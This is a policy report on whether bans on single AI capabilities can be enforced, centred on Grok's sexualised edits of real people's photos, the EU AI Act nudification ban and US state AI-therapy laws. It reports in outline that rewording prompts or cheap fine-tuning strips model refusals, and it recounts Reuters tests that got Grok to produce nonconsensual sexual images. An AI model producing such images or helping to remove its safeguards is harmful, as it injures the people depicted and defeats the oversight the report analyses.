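# Whether a ban on one capability can be enforced in general-purpose AI models

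## What it means to ban a capability in a model built for many tasks

A general-purpose AI model is one trained on broad data that can do many tasks nobody listed in advance. The same model may write letters, explain chemistry and produce computer code, and some can also edit photographs. Lawmakers have begun to ban particular capabilities, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent. The provider (the company or person that puts a model or AI product on the market) then adds a safeguard, meaning any measure intended to stop the model from producing the prohibited output (the specific content or function that the law forbids). Users can often get the output anyway by rewording the request, retraining the model or switching to another one. Whether such a ban can be enforced depends a good deal on what the law forbids and what counts as enforcement.

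### Where the skills come from

A general-purpose model acquires its skills through training rather than having engineers write them one by one. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, engineers feed the model an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) whenever the model makes a mistake. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model gets lines of text with words missing and has to fill in the blanks. To do this well for arbitrary sentences, the model has to build an internal representation of how words relate to each other, which then also serves for tasks it was not trained on. Some of the resulting skills are "emergent capabilities", which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare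 and colleagues, 2026) defines as abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

A skill that arises in this way can serve many purposes. A model that fills in part of a photograph with matching light and texture can remove a stranger from a holiday picture, change the colour of a jacket for a shop's catalogue, or make a clothed woman appear naked. A model that explains why two substances react can help a student, a factory safety officer or a poisoner. The unlawful uses have no separate component that developers could remove.

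This report distinguishes a model's behaviour from its capability, which is what the model can be brought to do with reasonable effort, whether or not it normally does it. After pre-training, developers adjust a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new data. One common form is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves the underlying capability in place. Two other measures target the capability itself. Data filtering leaves material on a subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or skills. An output filter is a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the prohibited ones.

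### Four things a law can forbid

People speak loosely of "banning a capability", but most of the bans they have in mind forbid something else.

A law can forbid a particular use of a technology. Some state and local governments, for example, have barred officials from using facial recognition without restricting the software itself. A law can also forbid an output, such as a sexual picture of a real person made by an image generator without that person's consent. It can forbid selling a product for a particular purpose, so an app advertised as a therapist may be illegal even though the same model is legal when sold as a writing aid. Or it can target a capability of the model itself. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came close to this. It would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially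 enabling critical harm.

These bans differ in what proof they need and in what the provider must do to comply. One picture is enough to show that a generator produced a prohibited output, and an advertisement may be enough to show what a product was for. It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability, because a tester who fails to bring it out may just not have been clever enough. Refusal training and a good output filter might satisfy a ban on an output, but not a ban on a capability, because the capability would still be in the model.

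Legislators have mostly preferred to regulate uses. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found 127 prohibitions in laws, guidance, strategies and bills outside the United States and China. In their slightly coarser scheme, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, meaning a specified harmful result regardless of design or intent. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, against a fifth of the capability prohibitions, and none of the 127 defines the threshold at which a capability would be forbidden. This record probably understates what a carefully drafted capability ban could do. Schwab and colleagues point out that an evaluator can test for a capability before release, whereas the authorities can act against a use only after someone has misused the model.

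If the capability already exists, the law has fewer options. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on injunctions and AI, lists two: an order to destroy the model that has the capability, and an order not to use it. An outsider cannot easily confirm that a firm has complied with either. Weights can be copied quickly, and further training can make a derivative model hard to recognise, so a court that orders deletion relies on the firm's sworn statement that it has complied.

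### Hosted models, open-weight models and three ways round a ban

How much a provider can do about this depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can see and block requests and fix the model for every user at once. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see how people use it or take it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because, once the weights are released, the risks cross borders and cannot be reversed. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than one year behind the best closed models on prominent tests.

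The simplest form of circumvention, which means getting a prohibited output despite a safeguard, is prompting. The user rewords the request, wraps it in a story or splits it into harmless-looking pieces until the model complies. The provider of a hosted model is well placed to resist this, since it can train better refusals, add an output filter and close the accounts of people who keep trying. But stricter filters cause more over-blocking, the stopping of lawful requests by mistake. A filter strict enough to catch every poisoner will also block some chemistry students. With an open-weight model, a user who wants the prohibited output can leave the filter off.

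Fine-tuning is the other form of circumvention, and it is cheap on an open-weight model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) (2026)* reviews the experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly one hundred examples. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections of a closed model through its provider's own fine-tuning service, so hosting a model does not by itself prevent this kind of circumvention. A provider that runs such a service can inspect the data that customers upload, but that may not be enough. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on innocent data also weakens a model's refusals, and a check for forbidden material would not flag such data. These experiments used older models, and the prices and numbers of examples will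 differ for newer ones. The developer of an open-weight model has its chance to act before release. Afterwards, the sites that host downloads can remove altered copies. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers but a poor one for motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere.

The remaining way around a ban is substitution, which means reaching the same end with a different product, substance or model that the ban does not cover. No single provider can prevent this, however good its safeguards, because the user has gone elsewhere. Wang and colleagues give the example of European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. This gave them commercially desirable traits by a method outside the rules,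 with risks that may be as great or greater. A legislature can try to prevent substitution with a class ban, which covers everything that meets a general description instead of a list of named items. But a class ban applies only within the jurisdiction of the authority that enforces it. Most countries have to govern models built abroad by companies they can neither license nor tax, as Schwab and colleagues observe of the countries they studied.

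### What "enforced" can mean

People use "enforced" in two different senses when they talk about bans. The ban on murder is generally considered enforced even though murders still happen, because the police investigate, courts convict, and the prospect of prison presumably deters some people. But when someone gets an image generator to produce a forbidden picture, people often say the ban has failed, which implies that a ban is enforced only if nobody can break it.

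In the strictest sense, a ban is enforced when the output becomes impossible to get. In a weaker sense, it is enforced when the output becomes rarer or takes more money, skill or time to get. Wang and colleagues describe physical, economic and epistemic barriers that work this way, making an activity too difficult or expensive to carry out at scale. Having to retrain a model for $200 will not stop a determined person with the right skills, but most people who might casually ask a chatbot for something harmful lack those skills and will not acquire them. In the third sense, the act stays possible but those who commit it are liable to punishment, as with murder.

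In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook on generative AI, Coglianese and Crum (2025) firmly reject the strictest meaning of a ban as a general standard. They argue that regulation manages risks and does not necessarily prevent them entirely; a society that banned every sharp object because some danger remained would lose a great deal.

There are still reasons to hold software to a stricter standard than the law against murder. Police cannot intervene in every quarrel, but every request to a hosted model passes through machines that one company controls. If the company could have stopped the output and did not, "we punish offenders" sounds like an excuse. Software also repeats an act cheaply and very fast, so a small failure rate can mean many victims. For a few harms, such as an engineered pandemic, even one failure may be too many, and punishment afterwards would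 not undo the damage.

The argument from control is strong for hosted models but very weak for open-weight ones, because developers have about as little control over a model they have released as a knife manufacturer has over a knife it has sold. The argument from catastrophe applies to both, and it places the heaviest demands on open-weight developers, who are least able to meet them.

Punishment works only if somebody notices the offence. Of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, 56 percent do not specify who would detect a breach. Absolute bans lack a means of detection more often than conditional ones, with 27 of 39 specifying none. Many of these bans are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or pressure on reputations. These methods can work for murder, which usually leaves a body and a bereaved family, but they work less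 well when a model gives a banned answer on someone's own laptop.

### The case for regulating uses, and the reply

If models are hard to constrain, perhaps the law should regulate how people use them instead. Wang and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach. One model can power a hiring tool, a writer of children's stories and a coding assistant, which raise different concerns about discrimination, unsuitable material and insecure code. A rule for the model has to ignore these differences and rely on technical properties, such as the amount of computing used in training. Regulators can measure these properties easily, but they are poor indicators of harm. A computing threshold can miss a disinformation bot trained with little computing and cover a harmless climate model. Tests of the model alone have a similar defect, because harm depends on users, institutions and later adjustments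 that the tests leave out.

Coglianese and Crum reach a related conclusion by comparing general-purpose models to knives. No single law governs knives. Governments restrict carrying certain types in public, airports keep nearly all of them out of the cabin, surgeons need a licence, and anyone who stabs someone faces criminal and civil liability. They suggest that a general-purpose model is like a Swiss army knife that can change the shape of its own blades, and that no regulator could foresee enough of its uses to prescribe its design. But they think rules on use are insufficient, because liability applies only after the harm, and it may be unclear whether the developer, the firm that adapted the model or the user should be liable. They would prefer to require firms to plan for the risks of their models, monitor them, and open their plans to audit.

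Much of this argument applies to comprehensive regulation of models and less to a ban on one capability. A legislature that forbids sexual images of identifiable people does not need a computing threshold as a proxy for harm, because it has named the harm. It also does not have to foresee every use of the model. Coglianese and Crum themselves allow that performance standards, which set a result and leave the method to the firm, could suit known and well-defined problems in specific applications, provided that regulators can test for compliance. The remaining objections are substitution and the difficulty of testing.

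The objection to regulating only uses is that some harms are complete once the output exists. Wang and colleagues concede this, and would permit rules on the technology itself under three conditions: rules on conduct are impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. One of their examples is intimate images made without consent. The software does the damage immediately, cheaply and at scale, while a prosecution or takedown order comes after the victim's picture has started to circulate. Requiring image generators to filter out such pictures would act earlier, though they admit that such filters have not been fully successful so far. The sexual images that users obtained from the chatbot Grok and the European Union's ban on systems that generate such images are also relevant to the argument for regulating the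 technology.

Someone who gets a prohibited answer about dangerous biology must still obtain materials, run equipment, and grow and test cultures before they can release a pathogen. Suppliers or licensing authorities can intervene at several of these steps, so the law can prevent an attack even if a model gives some prohibited answers. This is not possible with a prohibited picture, because the harm is done once the model produces it. How well these controls work depends on how far AI weakens the later barriers. Wang and colleagues think AI could weaken them by collapsing several steps into one or by finding methods that use uncontrolled materials.

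Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, note that specific rules for providers are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while principles adapt better. For the most advanced models, they recommend starting with principles under close supervision and making the rules more specific over time. A ban on a single output specifies the result from the start, but it can leave open how hard the provider must try to prevent that output. A court will have to settle that when a user gets round the safeguard.

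## Sexual images of real people: Grok and the European Union's ban

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, X added a tool that let users edit photographs other people had posted. Many users asked Grok to undress the woman in a picture or put her in a bikini, and Grok often published the result under her own photograph. Some of the people in the pictures were children. Small websites had offered this service for years, but Grok drew the most public attention, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026), a guide from the German news site netzpolitik.org to the European Union's new ban on AI systems that make such pictures. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

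### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies abuse on social networks. Its researchers sampled 20,000 of the images Grok made on X over eleven days around the new year. They classed about 65 percent as sexualised and judged that 101 showed children. Scaling these results up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in those days gives over three million sexualised images and about 23,000 of children.

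With a sample this large, chance could shift the 65 percent by only about a percentage point. The estimate for children rests on just 101 pictures, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age by eye adds an error that is harder to measure. A bigger problem is that the Center counted people in underwear and swimwear as sexualised and did not look at the requests behind the images. The three million therefore include pictures of people who never existed as well as altered photographs of real women. The figure is good evidence that Grok made sexual pictures on a very large scale, but it does not show how many real people were victims.

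### X's restrictions and the Reuters tests

On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. The following week, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that X would block requests for such images in countries where they were illegal.

These measures left gaps. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, noted that they did not apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* describes deeper problems with blocking by country. Users can get around a block with a VPN, a service that hides where an internet connection comes from. Even when they don't, the block depends on where the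 user is, and the person in the picture may live elsewhere. Someone in a country without a block can make a fake picture of a woman in Britain, and it can circulate there within minutes.

Reuters tested whether the restrictions worked. Its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues, all clothed, and asked for sexual or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused near-identical requests.

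X's announcements had thus not fixed the problem. Three rival companies had trained or filtered their models well enough to refuse plain requests of this kind, so xAI could have done the same with the technology available in January 2026.

A hundred or so requests are too few to show much beyond that. The fall in the rate from 82 percent to 67 percent between the rounds could be due to chance, since a gap of that size would arise about one time in ten even if nobody had changed anything. The reporters were also deliberately probing the safeguards, so their results do not show how often an ordinary user would have succeeded. The rival models' refusals do not mean that they were unable to make such pictures. Koever notes that users can get round OpenAI's and Google's blocks.

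### What the regulation forbids

The ban is part of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI from 2024. Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the member states adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which adds two entries to the list.

Point (ba) covers realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, whether or not a real child appears in it. Point (bb) has a narrow exception for people with a legal right to produce such material, for example police investigators or testers checking whether a system complies. Both points forbid anyone to put on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates such material.

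On their own, these two points would outlaw almost every capable image generator, because a patient user can get a forbidden picture out of nearly any of them. A further paragraph, Article 5(1a), narrows the ban so that it applies to a provider only if the system fails one of two tests.

The intended-purpose test is the simpler one. A system fails it if the provider built or sold it to make the forbidden material. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, including in advertising, so a website's promise to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph is almost enough by itself to show that it fails the test.

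The safeguards test applies to all other systems, and a system fails it only if three conditions are met. The forbidden output must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, so a single freak result is not enough. Users must be able to get it without "significant technical modification". And the provider must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse once someone observes or reports it.

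A separate rule applies to users. A deployer, the AI Act's word for a person or organisation that uses an AI system, breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making forbidden material. Someone who comes across such a picture by accident has not broken it, and neither has a designer who uses a badly protected generator to draw furniture. The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out anyone who uses a system for purely personal, non-professional activity, which includes most of the people who use AI to undress a classmate or a former girlfriend. National criminal law still covers what they do.

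Recital 12, in the explanatory preamble, defines intimate material narrowly as genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts and sexually explicit activity. The depiction must be believable as the real person's face, voice or body, so cartoons and physically impossible figures fall outside the definition. Medical images and virtual clothes-fitting also fall outside it if intimate parts stay covered or the person consents. Article 5(1b) exempts edits, such as brightening an existing picture, that do not increase exposure or change the nature of a sexual act.

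This excludes much of what made Grok notorious. An edit that puts a woman in a bikini humiliates her and, by the Center's definition, sexualises her, but it does not reveal her intimate parts, and the recital expressly excludes such partly nude pictures. She may have remedies under national laws on privacy and the right to one's image, which the regulation does not affect. But many of the three million images would probably have been lawful under point (ba) even if the ban had already been in force.

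### Why the capability stays lawful

For general-purpose models, the new rule imposes a duty of care on the provider, although officials and journalists call it a ban on nudifying tools. According to recital 12, the prohibition should not prevent providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to make intimate images. A company may train and keep a model that could produce them, provided that it does not sell the model for that purpose and puts adequate safeguards around it.

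The recital also gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, detection of abuse, and a way for people to report it. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. The provider has to allow for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards.

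Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, which a strict judge could take to mean that users should almost never get it. Under the recital, however, a sufficient reduction is enough. Recitals guide the reading of an EU law but cannot override its articles, so a provider that relies on the softer wording is taking a risk. But the softer reading fits the rest of the provision better, because the article also requires providers to correct misuse that people observe or report. That requirement would make little sense if a provider were in breach whenever a user obtained the output.

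The state-of-the-art standard gives the Reuters comparison legal weight it lacked in January. If three competitors can refuse a plain request, a fourth will struggle to argue that its failure to refuse was reasonable. The standard should rise as the leading companies improve, but it could stay low if they all neglect the problem.

### How the tests apply to four products

**A nudifying app** is the case the drafters had most clearly in mind. The operator would probably argue that the site serves only people who have permission, and that users tick a box to confirm it. Under Recital 12, however, a system intended for making intimate images needs a means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person depicted. A tick from the person uploading the photograph doesn't demonstrate that the person in it consented. The app would very probably fail the safeguards test as well,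 since making the forbidden picture takes no technical skill.

**A hosted chatbot with weak filters.** A chatbot that writes emails and edits holiday pictures passes the intended-purpose test, so whether the ban applies depends on its safeguards. Grok would probably violate the ban if it still behaved as it did in January 2026. The output was foreseeable because newspapers had reported it widely, and Reuters reproduced it dozens of times with ordinary requests. A regulator would still have to check how many of those images showed intimate parts or explicit acts.

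The harder case is a chatbot that refuses plain requests but complies with an elaborate one. Rewording a request is not a technical modification, so the provider has to anticipate the tricks that circulate among users, though not every possible one, and must block new ones when they appear. Koever adds that for general chatbots the ban applies only to the part of the system that makes the forbidden content, so a company can keep the rest of the service running.

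The ban may not cover an open-weight image model released only as a file of weights. Article 5 prohibits AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. But many developers publish their weights with software that runs them, and recital 12 mentions open-source releases when discussing what corrections a provider can reasonably make, so the drafters evidently expected the ban to cover some of these products. The AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not apply to Article 5.

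If the model does count as a system and undresses people on a plain request, without modification, the developer must show adequate safeguards. Many such tools lack them. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, covered a European watchdog's study of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The study found that seven of the nine top image tools there would undress a woman when asked plainly, and that only 3 percent of tools had any moderation.

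If a user removes a developer's filter, the developer's responsibility depends on whether the removal is a "significant technical modification", a phrase the regulation does not define. A user may be able to switch the filter off by changing a line of code. If that change is too small to count as significant, the developer is responsible for what the unfiltered model does and has to build the protection into the weights, for instance by removing nudity from the training data. If the change does count, a filter that anyone can delete may be enough to comply.

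Someone unconnected to the developer of an open model can download it, train it on nude photographs and upload the result. If the uploader describes the new version as a tool for undressing people, it fails the intended-purpose test as plainly as any nudifying app. It is difficult to decide who is legally responsible for it.

### Who is the provider after fine-tuning

According to Koever, whoever deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, has created a new system and is liable for it. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns on automated decisions, had pressed for something similar, warning that holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

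The new provisions do not state this rule explicitly. Article 25 of the AI Act, which the European Union amended in the same regulation, most clearly describes how responsibility passes from one provider to another. Someone who alters a system in certain ways replaces the original company as the provider of that specific system. But Article 25 was written for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a nudifying tool is a prohibited system.

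Koever's reading has better support in the Act's general definition of a provider, which is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Someone who retrains another developer's model and publishes it fits that description reasonably well, as does a company that builds a website on someone else's open model.

The original developer may still be responsible. It remains the provider of the version it released, and that version must itself pass the safeguards test. Whether the developer must also guard against retraining depends again on what makes a modification "significant". If the word refers to effort, developers are more exposed, because fine-tuning is cheap and a court might find it hard to call a $200 job significant. If it refers to what was changed, any retraining that alters the weights would qualify,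 and the developer would be responsible only for what users can do without retraining. The second reading is more natural, since the text refers to technical modification and not to cost, and it agrees with Koever's account. But it also leaves a gap, because a developer could release a model with weak safeguards, knowing that a hobbyist will remove them within days.

The stranger may be anonymous and outside Europe, in which case nobody can fine them, even though they are legally the provider. Someone who retrains a model and keeps it at home is even harder to reach, and criminal law would again have to deal with what they do with the pictures.

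### Disputes over where the line should be

An article in Just Security makes the most ambitious argument about the Grok affair, which is that regulators should govern capabilities at the level of the model. Laws on social networks assume that the platform supplies a capability, such as hosting or search, and that users supply the content, so the platform's job is to find and delete unlawful posts and punish the users. Once Grok was part of X, the platform itself made the content, and a user needed only a one-line request to get it. Deleting pictures afterwards doesn't stop Grok from making more, and the work of deletion grows with the number of pictures. The article predicts that the same reasoning will spread to models that can write malware, impersonate particular people or explain how to make dangerous substances.

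The article's diagnosis is persuasive for Grok. Its remedy is less radical than it sounds, because the article mostly objects to an "ungated" capability, one that anyone can use with a trivial request. A model that refuses such requests would meet much of the objection even though it could still make the pictures. The EU took roughly this position in its safeguards test.

The argument is less likely to hold for other capabilities. Just Security itself attributes the speed of the regulators' response to an existing consensus: nobody defends child sexual abuse material, and hardly anyone defends fake nudes of unwilling people. Malware is different because security staff write attack code to test their own networks. A rule that treated every such output as a product defect would stop a lot of useful work.

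Other critics think the ban misses part of the trade in sexual deepfakes. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, they report that 50 members were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. But only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated images of themselves live on a site. The other cases included search results whose content had disappeared or perhaps never existed.

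Twenty-two members appeared on what the brief calls gateway sites, which put a link to a nudifying tool next to a named woman's biography or official portrait. A gateway site generates no images itself, so a ban on AI systems that generate them does not obviously cover it, even though its operators choose the victims and direct customers to the tool. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want to impose duties on the companies these sites depend on, including app stores, payment firms and domain name registrars.

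Extending the ban to gateway sites seems sensible, since they have little legitimate purpose, but open-weight models are a harder problem. In *Addition to the AI Act*, AlgorithmWatch's brief on the proposal, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but asked legislators to keep it from applying to legitimate uses. The exemptions in recital 12 for medicine, clothes-fitting and consensual images largely meet that request. However, they do not help a university laboratory that publishes an open-weight image model and cannot tell how much protection would count as adequate.

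Because of that uncertainty, the law can be criticised as vague. "Reasonable", "adequate", "reliably" and "significant" leave room for argument, and the highest fines in the AI Act depend on them. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban began, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so companies must already obey a rule whose official explanation is unfinished. In the law's defence, courts routinely apply words like "reasonable" to car makers and surgeons, and a fixed list of required filters would soon be out of date. Vagueness also matters less in extreme cases, since no plausible reading of "adequate" covers a service with no filter at all.

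Other critics think a new law was unnecessary, or at least that existing laws should have been properly tried first. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required the largest platforms to deal with illegal content and systemic risks. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the ban through the Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that legislators had perceived a "lacuna", or gap, in how the law dealt with deepfakes. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* helps show where that gap was. The Digital Services Act covers Grok because Grok is part of a very large platform, but it has little power over stand-alone nudifying apps. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for X, over which the Commission had powers before the first picture appeared, than for the small websites.

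### Who enforces the ban

Which authority enforces the ban depends on the product. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and Koever describes the ban as a national task, which in Germany falls to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. The regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI. But the European Union's regulation reserves two kinds of system for the AI Office, a department of the Commission: those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and those that form part of a very large platform or search engine. Grok seems to fall under the AI Office on either ground. A small nudifying site that uses another company's model falls under a national authority.

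Some countries were not ready to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about Belgium, Austria and Croatia, which still lacked a proper enforcement framework. Ireland's authority was only five months old when the ban began. The AI Office handles the largest companies, so these weaknesses matter most for nudifying sites, which are also the most numerous offenders.

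A national authority that finds a case under the AI Office's authority can ask the office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will. The Commission states that individuals can file a complaint or enforce the ban directly in court, so they do not have to wait for either body.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two. A nudifying site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000. The lower limit is meant to protect start-ups from ruin, but it also protects the businesses that the ban was meant to close. If an authority can find these businesses, an order to leave the market is a greater threat to them than the fine.

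### The first days of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published by the online publication Indicator, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifying websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the same count from research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, and added that the only site that had apparently gone offline was governed by Estonian law.

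Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a photorealistic image of an invented woman or man, to avoid using a real person's photograph without consent. None of the sites rejected the image because of its content. Eight started undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The ban protects identifiable people, so undressing an invented one is lawful, and a site with excellent checks might in principle have allowed the image because it recognised the face as synthetic. This is hard to believe of sites whose main safeguard appears to be a checkbox, but the test cannot rule it out. To settle the question, the article proposes that regulators either get a full view of how the sites process pictures or set up protected tests with real photographs donated for the purpose.

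Two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In these cases, regulators have to enforce the ban against the website rather than Alibaba. The sites also relied on ordinary American companies, including Google and Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online. Those companies are much easier to find than the sites' operators, so regulators could also act through them.

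On the first day of the ban, the Commission sent formal questions to Apple's app store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudifying apps off their services. It used the Digital Services Act because the new ban is aimed at those who supply or use the AI system, not the services where people find it. If the app stores respond, casual users will find the tools less easily, but a determined user can still reach them by typing in a web address.

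Sites were online on the day the ban began, but that does not show the ban failed, because no authority could have finished an investigation by then. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared a ban that nobody enforces to a speed limit without cameras. The comparison fits the small sites. Companies such as xAI have assets in Europe and a reputation to protect, so the prospect of a fine may change their behaviour before anyone imposes one.

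### Inquiries and rules outside the ban

Regulators acted against X before the new law. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act in January 2026. Just Security describes Ofcom's approach as treating Grok as a system with safety duties that apply before any harm occurs. French prosecutors also opened an inquiry, and authorities in countries including Australia, Brazil, Canada, India and Japan pressed X under existing laws. The European Commission began its own investigation of X in January 2026, which Tech Policy Press argued must produce results if the Digital Services Act is to fulfil its potential.

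Britain and the United States have also gone further than the EU on removal. Both now require platforms to take down intimate images made with AI within 48 hours, as Shultz and colleagues note, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. The American rule comes from the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law that also makes publishing such images a crime. A removal rule applies whichever model made the image, so people can't avoid it by switching to an open-weight model. The rule's weakness is that someone, usually the woman pictured, must first find the image and report it.

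## Bans on a purpose: AI therapy in Illinois and emotion recognition at work

A company can break the EU's rule on sexual images if its generator has poor safeguards, even if it never advertised the generator for undressing people. Other bans depend almost entirely on purpose, as chemical-weapons law does in part. Illinois banned AI psychotherapy in August 2025, and the AI Act's ban on inferring people's emotions at work and in schools has applied since February 2025. A general chatbot can console someone who is depressed, or judge whether an employee sounds angry, whatever its provider sells it for. Both bans may therefore just push people towards products that aren't labelled as therapy or emotion recognition.

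### The therapy laws of Illinois and Nevada

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which began as House Bill 1806, bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one.

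The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational materials that are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. The peer support exemption does not help a chatbot company, because it covers only help from people who have lived through mental illness or addiction.

Much of the Act concerns licensed therapists. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let AI detect a client's emotions, make therapeutic decisions on its own or produce a treatment plan that they have not reviewed. They also may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. The Act puts no duty on clients, who can still ask ChatGPT for comfort themselves.

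The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in effect since July 2025, deals more directly with software. An AI provider may not state or imply that its system can give professional mental health care, or that it is a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor, and may not knowingly program the system to make such claims. The provider also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional care if a human provided it. The state has to sue to impose the penalty of up to $15,000 per violation, whereas the Illinois department can impose its penalty itself.

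Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do a counsellor's mental health work, and limits licensed practitioners to administrative uses. According to NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide from the state's association of social workers, its members may still use AI tools to help with therapy, assessment and diagnosis. That is a generous reading, because the law's list of permitted tasks covers things like appointments, billing and records.

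Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont have since passed similar laws, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

### Why a general chatbot may fall outside

Nevada's law fairly clearly does not cover a general assistant, because the provider does not claim to offer mental health care and has not specifically programmed the assistant to give it. The law also requires the state to publish advice about using AI for people seeking relief from a mental health condition, so the legislature evidently expected them to keep using it.

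The Illinois Act is less clear, because it has no exemption for general products and "improve" is a broad word. A chatbot that talks someone through a panic attack has arguably improved that person's mental health. The provider's best argument is that the Act covers services provided *to* diagnose, treat or improve mental health, which implies a purpose, and that a general assistant's purpose is to answer whatever people ask. The Act's stated aim, to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, supports this reading. The provider could also rely on the self-help exemption, though a conversation about one person's troubles is not much like a self-help book.

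Both laws may discourage companies from training general assistants to recognise despair, ask sensible questions and suggest coping techniques. Such training probably makes an assistant safer for people in distress, but it also makes the assistant look more like something programmed to provide care, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company avoid the subject.

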